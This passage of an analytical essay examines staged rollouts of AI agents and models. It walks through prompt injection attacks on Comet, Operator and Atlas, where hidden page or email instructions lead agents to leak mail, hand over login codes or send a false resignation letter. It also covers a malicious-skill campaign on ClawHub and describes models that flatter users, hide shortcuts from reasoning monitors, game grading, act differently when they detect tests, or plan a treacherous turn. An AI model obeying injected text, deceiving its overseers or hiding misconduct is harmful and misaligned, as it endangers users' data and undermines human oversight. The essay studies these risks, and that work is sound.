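Perplexity also learned of its browser's main weakness before releasing it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the security firm's April 2025 audit, which Perplexity had commissioned. The testers built web pages that stole a user's email when the user asked Comet to summarise them. They disguised one page as a check against abuse and used it to instruct the agent to copy the text of a second page, which redirected the agent to the user's Gmail. The agent then sent the messages to the testers' server. Perplexity's security lead credited the audit with helping the company close these gaps before launch.

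Sixteen days after the launch, Comet could still follow malicious instructions hidden in a page that a user asked it to summarize. Brave's engineers were building their own agent and examined Comet for comparison. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a login code from Perplexity, read the code in Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply could take over the user's Perplexity account.

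Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, so Brave published its account a week later. Later tests showed that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack.

The limited release gave Brave's engineers a working copy of Comet, but they did not need other users' experience to find the flaw. They would probably have found it just as quickly after a public launch, when many more people would have been at risk, so the benefit of the limited release in this case was lower exposure. Perplexity could have learned of the flaw with even less exposure by giving rival engineers a copy before it had any customers.

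There is also no sign that the findings delayed the next stage. When LayerX reported in late August that a malicious link could extract a user's email, Perplexity allegedly replied that it saw "no security impact". On 1 October, Brave reported a second vulnerability to Perplexity. When users asked Comet about a screenshot, the agent would follow instructions in text that people could hardly see, such as pale blue letters on yellow. Perplexity opened Comet to everyone the next day. Chaikin and Sahib published the details on 21 October in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*.

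Perplexity had only one day to stop the launch, but it had known about the general weakness since April. In its announcement, the company emphasized demand. Millions of people had joined the waitlist, according to PPC Land, and new users asked 6 to 18 times as many questions on their first day with the browser as they had before. Three weeks after the launch, Perplexity's security team described prompt injection as an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

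The later stages followed a similar course. Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) reported that Perplexity released Comet for Android on 20 November. In December, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described hidden instructions that made the public version show phishing links, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. ActiveFence and LayerX both sell security services and benefit from publicity, but Brave's repeated tests and Perplexity's own fixes support their general account.

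### Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas

During the preview of OpenAI's agent Operator, Embrace The Red showed that web pages could trick it into giving away private data. Keegan reports in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer* that in tests before the release, the agent made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, for example by emailing the wrong person or getting a medication reminder wrong. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which warned that Operator might meet "novel use cases post-deployment" and make different kinds of mistakes there.

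Six months later, OpenAI combined Operator's browsing with research tools and a terminal, a program for running code, to make ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company built on controls from Operator's preview. In one test, agents had to ignore irrelevant instructions on web pages. The first version of Operator did so in 82% of cases, a later version in 89% and ChatGPT agent in 95%.

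But progress was uneven. In another test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch and hand over sensitive information. ChatGPT agent resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the later Operator. These figures are for the model alone, without the monitors and confirmations around it.

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's recruited testers also found seven universal exploits before the release. When OpenAI released the agent to more users, it responded to the risks partly by limiting what the agent could do. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not extract its contents, and it restricted the terminal's internet access. The agent also paused if a user looked away while it was in an email or bank account.

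It is unclear how much Operator's users contributed to this. According to the system card, several of its test scenarios came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The preview clearly gave OpenAI a working set of controls to extend, but that does not show that users discovered failures.

A limited release can also help people who use a different company's product. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. This is one side's account, but the timing is consistent with it, since Brave had published its advice on Comet two months earlier.

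Two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI announced that it had found a new class of attacks and had sent all users a version of the agent trained to resist them. OpenAI found the attacks using a language model it had trained to attack the agent, according to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). This model writes a hidden instruction and tries it on a simulation of the agent. It then reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the instruction and tries again.

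In one attack, the attacking model plants a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email while working on it and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI says some of the model's strategies had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI made the discovery after launching Atlas, but the search did not depend on having users. OpenAI could in principle have run it before the launch, although the attacking model might have been weaker then.

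### Actions in Edge and Dots

Microsoft limited its preview of Actions in Edge to a small set of volunteers and researchers who understood the risks, and gave the agent few permissions. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) explains that the agent could by default visit only sites on an approved list, though users could add others. The agent could not download files or use saved passwords.

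Microsoft already knew that prompt injection worked, because its own security teams had published attacks on early browser agents. It wanted to use the preview to test defences. One, called Spotlighting, helps the model separate the user's instructions from the content of a web page. Another monitors the model's internal activity for signs that outside text has diverted it from the task. Microsoft promised to report how well both worked. The preview can produce useful evidence even if no user finds a new flaw, but it can't show how the agent behaves with access to saved passwords or downloads, because Microsoft disabled both.

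OpenAI's Dots have much more freedom. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. A Dot might monitor a user's internet bills for months and look for a better deal when the price rises.

The first stage was open only to Pro subscribers. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed this limit to the computing cost and said that a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its customers learn how people used the product. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported on 20 November that the company had begun a trial on the $20-a-month Plus plan. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that all Plus subscribers could use the agents.

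OpenAI attributed this expansion to greater efficiency. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presented it as a move against a competitor. Regulatory approvals delayed it for users in Europe. None of these reasons is a finding from the early cohort. OpenAI may also have checked the agents' safety record before expanding, but when a stage ends because computing has become cheaper, its length need not depend on how many failures the company has found.

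The agents gained new abilities on the same day. They can now sign in to websites through a password manager. American subscribers can also approve purchases that a Dot proposes, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI also added a view where users can watch, redirect or stop background work. If a problem appears in December, the company will have to work out whether the new users, the new permissions or both caused it.

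### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An earlier case involves a chatbot rather than an agent, but its limited release is unusually well documented. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew at each step.

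Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, which answers people preferred and how much they used the product. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' response and released the new version.

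OpenAI rolled out the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, user feedback and internal signals showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The limited trial gave false reassurance, and a larger one would not have helped, because people tend to reward flattery in the moment. The measure was also closely related to the cause of the fault, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it by the same kind of rating. A high score may have meant only that the training had worked.

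The expert testers' doubts were the better signal, and OpenAI said that launching had been the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even if the numbers looked good. It also planned an extra test phase for volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback, since written comments can describe problems that ratings don't show.

An agent that skips checks could win high ratings in the same way.

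### Failures that companies fix quietly

The published record leaves out an unknown number of failures. A company that finds a fault during a beta can fix it without telling anyone, and has little reason to publicize it. Trail of Bits audited Comet in April 2025 but did not publish the audit until February 2026. OpenAI left the details of attacks and fixes out of its system card for ChatGPT agent to avoid giving attackers a guide. That precaution is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from judging what the tests found.

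Outside researchers have more reason than companies to publish the faults they find, because publication brings them recognition or customers. Suppose early users report 20 faults in a new agent and the company quietly fixes them all, while a security firm finds one more and writes about it. The public record would then contain only the fault that the security firm found.

The table of failures is therefore poor evidence that early users find nothing. It is better evidence of what limited stages miss, since a flaw that an outsider demonstrates after the public release must still have been present when those stages ended. But the company may have known about the flaw and accepted the risk.

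The same bias probably explains why nearly all the published failures are attacks. A stolen mailbox makes a more striking demonstration than a booking for the wrong date, which usually ends as a complaint to customer support. Operator's 13% rate of serious mistakes suggests that accidents were common in early agents, but the companies have published no comparable figures from the limited releases described here. For the same reason, the absence of Actions in Edge and Dots from the table is weak evidence of how safe they are.

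### What real use adds to tests

Testers find many of the failures, but they can try only what they think of, which is one reason to involve users too. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that real use helps it notice subtle problems and learn what matters to people. For example, the company had not realised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Real use also shows what attackers are doing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster invents a believable story, more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. A test made up of crude commands would therefore make an agent look safer than it is. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05%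 of automated attacks that arrived directly in the chat, but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content.

Tests can also mislead because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A test mailbox may contain six messages, all from the same morning, one of which asks for a password. A model that has learned what tests look like may treat that message as suspicious but obey a similar one in a real mailbox with 12,000 messages. This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

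Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never fails those, but fails 5% of the time otherwise, including in real use. Its measured failure rate will be 1%, one-fifth of the real rate. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

Small details can change how an agent reacts. One of Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet succeeded with a fake system warning that contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it, so testing only the corrected version would have missed the successful attack.

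In real use, the mailboxes, websites and requests are genuine, so the model has no artificial set-up to recognise. But a tester knows which email contains the attack and can count how often the agent obeys it, whereas nobody has marked the hostile message in a customer's mailbox. Real use is therefore better than testing at revealing new kinds of failure, but worse at measuring how often a known kind occurs.

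A company can build tests from real sessions, as OpenAI did with its own staff's coding work. For a new agent, a limited release can supply the first such sessions, provided the early users do the same kinds of work as later users will.

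## Do attackers target early users or wait for the crowd?

If criminals attack a new agent's first users, the company can learn from those attacks before it widens the release. If they wait until the agent is popular, the first users see no attacks, and the attacks begin when millions of people have the product. The timing depends largely on how much an attack costs and how much it earns.

### When an attack pays

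An attack makes money when users reached × success rate × gain per victim is greater than its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt injection against a new shopping agent takes $20,000 of skilled work to prepare, succeeds against 1% of the users it reaches, and yields $5 per victim. Against a beta of 1,000 users, the attack brings in $50 (1,000 × 0.01 × $5). Against 10 million users, it brings in $500,000.

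The criminal breaks even at 20,000/(0.01 × 5), or 400,000 users. A small beta may therefore look safe because nobody has attacked it, even though the weakness is there from the first day. If the company expands from 100,000 users to a million in one step, an attack that would have lost the criminal $15,000 now earns $30,000, and the company has no sign of this change from the earlier stages.

A criminal who has already found a weakness has another reason to wait. If the company would fix the weakness after the first attack, the criminal can use it only once. Using it on the beta brings in $50, while saving it for the general release brings in $500,000 if nobody fixes it first. Even with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the weakness lasts that long, waiting is worth $500 on average, ten times as much as attacking the beta.

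A criminal who has found a weakness gains from waiting only while the number of users grows fast enough to outweigh the risk that the weakness will be fixed. If the number of users doubles every month and the weakness has a 20% chance of being fixed in that time, a month's delay multiplies the expected return by 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. If users increase by only 10% a month, the multiplier is 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, and the criminal does better to attack now. On these assumptions, attacks would tend to come late in a rollout or after it.

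Data on ordinary software fit the idea that attackers prefer widely used products. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, examined about 104,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026. Within two months of publication, attackers had exploited 1.8% of those in products from 13 large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 0.9% of those in products from other vendors outside China. Popularity may not explain the whole difference, because the large organisations' vulnerabilities were more often memory errors. Security companies also probably watch famous products more closely and so notice more of the attacks on them.

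### When a small group is worth attacking

Changing one number in the calculation can make even a small beta profitable to attack. The table keeps the success rate at 1%.

| Target | Users reached | Gain per victim | Cost of the attack | Income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beta | 1,000 | $5 | $20,000 | $50 | −$19,950 |
| General release | 10 million | $5 | $20,000 | $500,000 | +$480,000 |
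| Beta with valuable users | 1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | +$30,000 |
| Beta attacked with a reused method | 1,000 | $5 | $20 | $50 | +$30 |

Early users of agents are often worth more to attackers than the average user. A programmer who gives an agent access to a company's code and cloud accounts may be worth thousands of dollars to a thief, and a spy may want only one particular person. Limiting a beta to subscribers who pay $200 a month could make early users even more attractive targets, because it selects people and companies with more to steal.

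Reuse matters because agents share weaknesses. An instruction hidden in a popular web page can reach every agent that reads the page, whichever company built the agent. A method that criminals developed for a product with 10 million users may need only small changes to work on a new one, so the new product's users can face attacks that would not have been profitable to develop for that product alone.

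Some attackers also want recognition more than money. The security researchers who attacked browser agents during limited releases needed one working demonstration and no victims. For them, a famous company's newest product is a better target than an older one with more users. Their findings don't show whether criminals will attack later, because criminals have different motives.

### The honeymoon effect

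In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured how long new software goes before its first known vulnerability. They collected 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. They also collected more than 30,000 vulnerabilities made public between January 1999 and January 2008, counting only those for which someone had demonstrated a practical attack.

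For each release, the researchers compared the time from release to the first public vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. If the first interval was longer, they said the release had a honeymoon. They had reason to expect the opposite, because users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there, and reports slow as developers fix them.

Of the 700 releases, 431 (62%) had a honeymoon. The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days, and the first interval was typically 1.54 times as long as the second (1.8 times for major releases). If vulnerabilities were found at random and at a steady rate, the first interval would be longer in half the releases and the median ratio would be 1. The effect is clear but moderate. But successive versions of a program share code and vulnerabilities, so 700 releases provide less evidence than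 700 unrelated programs would.

Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon mainly to the time people need to become familiar with a program. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability had gone unnoticed in at least one earlier version, which suggests that it wasn't especially easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code as when it was in code that attackers could already have studied. Windows XP had 28 known vulnerabilities in its first year but 119 when it had been on sale for about six years, during the first year of its successor, Vista.

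One of their results weakens the case for a honeymoon. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the new version came out, because the developers had reused code with a known flaw. When the researchers included these cases, the median wait fell to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0. A new product built from familiar parts may therefore get no honeymoon. A new agent that can't resist a published prompt injection is likewise exposed to a known attack on its first day.

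The study also measured when flaws were publicly disclosed, not when they were first attacked. A flaw that a criminal found and quietly used would not appear in the data until someone else noticed it. The study covered general releases of popular programs, so the 110 days can't be used to estimate how long a small beta will stay safe.

### Has AI shortened the honeymoon?

No later study appears to repeat the measurement on newer software. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) restates the finding in terms of popularity, with more popular software having its first vulnerability disclosed sooner, but does not test it again. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a vulnerability in open-source software typically went undetected for 218 weeks. That figure measures the age of a flaw rather than the time from a release to its first flaw, and GitHub acknowledged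 that its method probably made the figure too high. Still, it suggests that finding flaws remained slow before AI could help.

AI has since made the search much faster. Mosk describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at this work, looks through a program for likely weak points and checks each one. It then writes up what it has found and includes an attack that works. This used to take a skilled researcher weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model.

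If attackers are delayed by having to learn the code, a model that can read all of it quickly should shorten the delay. And if AI also cut the cost of the shopping-agent attack from $20,000 to $200, the break-even point would fall from 400,000 users to 4,000, which is within the range of a limited beta.

But developers can use the same models to find flaws before a release. If they fix the ones attackers would have found first, the first attack could come later even as the number of published vulnerabilities rises. The honeymoon study's measure would not show this, because it does not distinguish between a flaw the developer found and one a criminal was already using. So far, the evidence shows that flaws are being found faster, but not that real attacks are coming sooner.

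For prompt injection, the honeymoon before the first attack on a new product may have been short from the start. An attacker doesn't need to know the agent's code and can simply try different wordings in a web page or an email. Brave's engineers reported their first attack on Perplexity's Comet browser 16 days after its launch, though one case can't establish a typical figure.

### OpenClaw, November 2025 to February 2026

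OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. It launched in November 2025 and spread rapidly in January 2026. Users can extend it with skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with code, that tell the agent how to do a particular task. Many skills come from a public registry called ClawHub. Malicious skills began to appear on 27 January.

The security company Koi began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed the campaign on 1 February, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills, and inflated download counts and ratings to rank higher. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for servers and AI services. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 of the malicious skills and found that 86% offered a harmless-looking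 task but first told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. Most of the attack was therefore conventional malware delivered in a new way.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that OpenClaw ran skills with all the agent's permissions. One bad skill could therefore reach everything the agent could. ClawHub at first had no automatic scanning, no check on the other software a skill relied on and no way to verify where a skill came from.

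Published counts of the malicious skills vary widely. Koi first reported 341, a figure cited in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). By 5 February, another security company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The two counts are consistent because Antiy was extending Koi's analysis.

*SkillGate* (2026) describes the 1,184 as roughly 20% of the skills on ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for a count of just over 800, also roughly 20%. Both can be right only if the total number of skills differed, at about 5,900 for the first count and 4,000 for the second. ClawHub was changing quickly, so the counts may come from different days. *MalSkillBench* collected the 703 skills from public repositories, and two accounts had supplied 81% of them.

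The lowest figure comes from a survey of several registries, also described in *SKILLLITE*, that set a stricter standard of proof and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills. *SoK* gives a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8%, far above the other estimates, but that figure probably includes skills with unintentional security weaknesses, which are much more common than deliberately malicious skills. The best-supported claim about the ClawHub campaign is that about a dozen accounts published more than 1,000 malicious skills within days.

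None of these figures measures the number of victims. A malicious skill may have had thousands of users or none, and its download count is unreliable because the attackers falsified those numbers. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a search on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, that lists OpenClaw installations, and reports of a flaw that let malicious websites take over OpenClaw agents. Counting exposed installations would not give the number of victims either, because some may never have been attacked, and some users may have installed a malicious skill on a machine that strangers could not reach. There appears to be no reliable public count of people who lost money or data.

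The timing fits attackers waiting for a crowd, but the cost of the attack doesn't explain the wait. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old. An attack that cost $50, succeeded against 1% of users and yielded $500 per victim would break even, on average, with only ten users. Criminals may not have heard of OpenClaw until everyone else did. Malicious skills may also have appeared earlier without anyone noticing, since Koi began looking only in late January.

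OpenClaw reached mass adoption without a staged rollout, so it can't show that staged rollout fails. A limited release might have delayed the attacks, but the delay would have helped only if the developers had used it to secure the registry. After the campaign, they arranged for the scanning service VirusTotal to check published skills every day, but warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet".

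### Claude Mythos and Gemini 4 Argon

Restricted release is meant to make attacks less worthwhile by lowering their success rate before attackers have the same tools. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because criminals could also use it to find software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software and open-source code first.

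Mosk counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name, though news reports often gave the total as 40. On 2 June, Anthropic added 150 organisations in fields such as power and health care, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

The restriction reportedly failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) said that a few people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. They got in through an outside contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that they said they acted out of curiosity. Anthropic opened an inquiry and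 told CBS News that it had so far found no breach beyond the contractor's systems. It does not appear to have published a final result.

These outsiders wanted the model itself, so the small number of users did not deter them. Restricting a release may even attract such people. Restricted access also becomes harder to protect as it widens, because each new organisation adds employees and contractors who could let someone in. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 1% chance of doing so in a given month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

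Google followed a similar course with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) said only that the model would be "rolling out soon". Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were vetted security specialists in Google's Fairwind Program, who received it without the usual guardrails. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google next planned to offer it to paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers, and gave no date for a general launch.

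Google began its staged rollout of Argon with a restricted release. But specialists who use the model to look for flaws in other companies' software will learn little about how it handles an ordinary subscriber's work. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. That is a good reason to give it to defenders early, though one discovery doesn't show that attackers would otherwise have found the same flaw.

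### Did the head start work?

Mosk provides the best evidence so far. He compared 13 organisations in Project Glasswing with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's rules barred from using the model. He also compared the 13 organisations with 26 large companies outside China that had no access at first, ending that comparison before the June expansion, which might have given some of them access.

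Relative to the Chinese companies, the Glasswing organisations more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month per organisation. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many vulnerabilities with a high potential impact, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The model therefore helped defenders find and repair serious flaws.

It is much less certain that this prevented attacks. The share of Glasswing vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change relative to the 26 other companies. Attackers exploited about 6.5 a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

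Dilution alone can produce this result. Before the launch, the Glasswing organisations had about 340 published vulnerabilities a month, of which attackers exploited 6.5, or 1.9%. If the organisations publish two-thirds more and attackers still exploit 6.5 a month, the share falls to 1.1% even though no one has prevented an attack.

If the defenders had found flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-days (flaws already under attack when they become public) should have fallen. Mosk found no such fall, but he notes that attackers had probably developed most of that period's zero-days before the launch. The numbers are also small. At about four a month, the expected total for six months is 24, and chance alone could easily move it by five in either direction. His data can therefore rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

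There is better evidence that publishing so many flaws did not help attackers much. Public demonstrations of how to exploit flaws in Glasswing products rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but actual exploitation did not. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the highest expected return, as the calculation at the start of this section predicts.

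Some of the benefit may have reached other companies. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos and now had to compete with it. Those who had worked only on Glasswing products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Part of the drop in Glasswing reports may have continued an earlier trend. Chinese and Russian companies had no access to Mythos, so their customers may be worse protected when attackers acquire similar tools.

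A head start also helps only if defenders can finish the repairs in time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic later wrote that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the repaired software to users. Patches protect users only once they are installed, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed them.

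Anthropic released its first public model of the same class on 9 June, only two months after the restricted launch, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The company had said it would do so only with much stronger safeguards against misuse, but other developers' models may lack them. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models perform about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos, comparable models would be available outside Anthropic's control between August and November 2026.

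### Failures that wait

Some failures stay hidden through the first stages of a rollout whether or not attackers are interested in early users. A flaw can go unnoticed by accident, as most of the first vulnerabilities in the honeymoon study had. Clark and colleagues found that 61% of the vulnerabilities in Windows Vista came from earlier versions of Windows, many of them from Windows 2000, which Microsoft had released seven years before Vista.

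An attacker can also deliberately hide harmful behavior in a skill. Suppose someone publishes a calendar skill that works correctly for 90 days and then starts copying the user's appointments to a stranger. A company that tests the skill for a month will see nothing wrong, whether it has 100 testers or 100,000. Only a test that lasts longer than the delay, or an inspection that finds the hidden instruction, can reveal the problem. If the trigger is instead something like a particular customer's name, even a long test may miss it.

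An attacker who waits earns nothing in the meantime and may never earn anything if someone inspects the code first. The ClawHub attackers apparently preferred speed, since most of their skills tried to install malware immediately. *MalSkillBench* also describes a few skills that changed an agent's standing instructions, so their influence could outlast the task for which the user installed them. *SoK* warns of a slower route, in which an agent that writes its own skills uses a malicious one as a template and copies the harmful part into new ones. Removing the original skill would then leave the copies in place.

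The most extreme version of this problem is a theoretical one, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, an AI has goals that conflict with those of the people who control it. While it is weak, it behaves well because they could otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It acts on its real goals only once it is too powerful for them to stop. Bostrom argued that good behaviour during the weak period is what one would expect from both a safe AI and a dangerous one that plans ahead.

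The same argument applies to a staged rollout if an AI's power depends partly on how widely people use it. An agent with 1,000 users and no access to payments has little to gain by disobeying, but one that runs in millions of accounts may have a lot to gain. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is dangerous. If a dangerous agent would behave as well in the beta as a safe one, a flawless beta leaves the chance at 1%. For ordinary accidents, however, each task completed without a failure is some evidence of a lower failure rate.

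Bostrom's argument depends on strong assumptions. The AI must have lasting goals of its own and some idea of how widely it is used. It must also hide its intentions in every copy and every test, and one slip could expose it. A less capable system would probably act too early and fail, which would warn people. This objection is also one of the better arguments for introducing more powerful agents gradually.

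The warning helps only if developers respond to it well. Training a model to stop showing signs of misconduct may remove the signs and leave the misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Taking shortcuts in training is very different from plotting against one's developers, but the result shows that a model can learn to conceal a fault without anyone intending it.

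Developers can test for strategic behaviour before a large release by giving a model a false opportunity to misbehave. Google ran such tests on Argon, which did not sabotage safety monitoring in them, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These tests can present a model with the powers it would have at full scale before it has any real users. They provide much weaker evidence if the model can tell that the opportunity is false.

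## Does waiting protect the user who waits?

Waiting protects a user only if somebody finds the faults in the meantime and fixes them or withdraws the product. The best evidence that this happens comes from software packages, the components that programmers download from public registries and build into their own programs. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of a popular package, the registry usually removes it within hours or days, so a project with a longer cooldown may never download it.

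### How long malicious packages last

In November 2025, William Woodruff, a software security engineer, examined ten attacks on packages. In eight of them, the malicious code was available for less than a week. A 14-day wait would have avoided all but one.

*Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* covers 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026. It is almost certainly the review GitHub cited when it made a three-day wait the default in its update tool, Dependabot, because the number of incidents, the years and the examples all match. A seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of the 21 attacks, shortened the exposure in two and made no difference in eight. Of the 16 attacks that involved malicious packages on a registry, it would have blocked 11.

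The review also gives some idea of how much each extra day of waiting helps. Of the 11 attacks, five ended within about five hours and three more within two days, so a three-day wait would have blocked at least eight. It would have missed one that lasted about five days, and the review's figures are too rough to tell whether it would have blocked the other two.

Neither list is a random sample. The two lists share at least five incidents, and both consist of attacks that many people noticed. GitHub published more than 6,500 warnings about malicious packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, in the year to May 2026, so a few dozen famous cases may not be typical. A malicious version of an obscure package may go undetected longer because fewer people look at it. Undiscovered attacks can't appear on any list, which makes waiting look more effective than it is.

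### Chalk, debug and axios

In September 2025, an attacker tricked a volunteer who maintained several npm packages into giving up his login details. The attacker then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which programmers together download more than two billion times a week. The added code ran in website visitors' browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments.

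Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* dates the exposure from 13:16 to about 15:15 UTC on 8 September. In those two hours, the malicious code reached at least 10% of the cloud environments in the security company's data. The thieves reportedly stole very little, and Wiz thought the main damage was the time companies spent checking their systems. A project that waited even three hours to install new releases would have avoided the problem.

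The attack on axios, a package that programs use to exchange data over the web, took more preparation. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account, and Trend Micro reports when the attackers published a hidden component and when scanners detected it.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2026 | The attackers approach the maintainer, posing as a company's founder, and later get him to install malware during a fake video meeting |
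| 30 March, 05:57 | They publish a harmless version of a new package, plain-crypto-js |
| 30 March, 23:59 | They publish a malicious version of it |
| 31 March, 00:05 | Automated scanners flag that version as malware |
| 00:21 | The attackers publish a version of axios that installs it |
| About 01:00 | They publish a second malicious version of axios; users report the problem and the attackers delete the reports |
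| 01:38 | Another axios developer warns the community and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both malicious versions of axios |

The scanners had flagged the hidden component 16 minutes before the first malicious version of axios appeared, but npm took another three hours to remove it. A waiting period therefore has to last until malicious code is removed, not just detected. Checking for warnings is also no substitute for waiting. A careful user who looked through the project's reported problems at 01:15 might have found no warnings, because the attackers were deleting them.

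Many organisations install new versions quickly enough to be caught in such a window. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package within a day of its release. Datadog calculates that waiting 12 hours would have avoided both the axios attack and an August 2025 attack called s1ngularity, whose malicious packages were available for about four hours. Thousands of developers still lost passwords and access keys in the s1ngularity attack, according to *Dependency cooldowns*.

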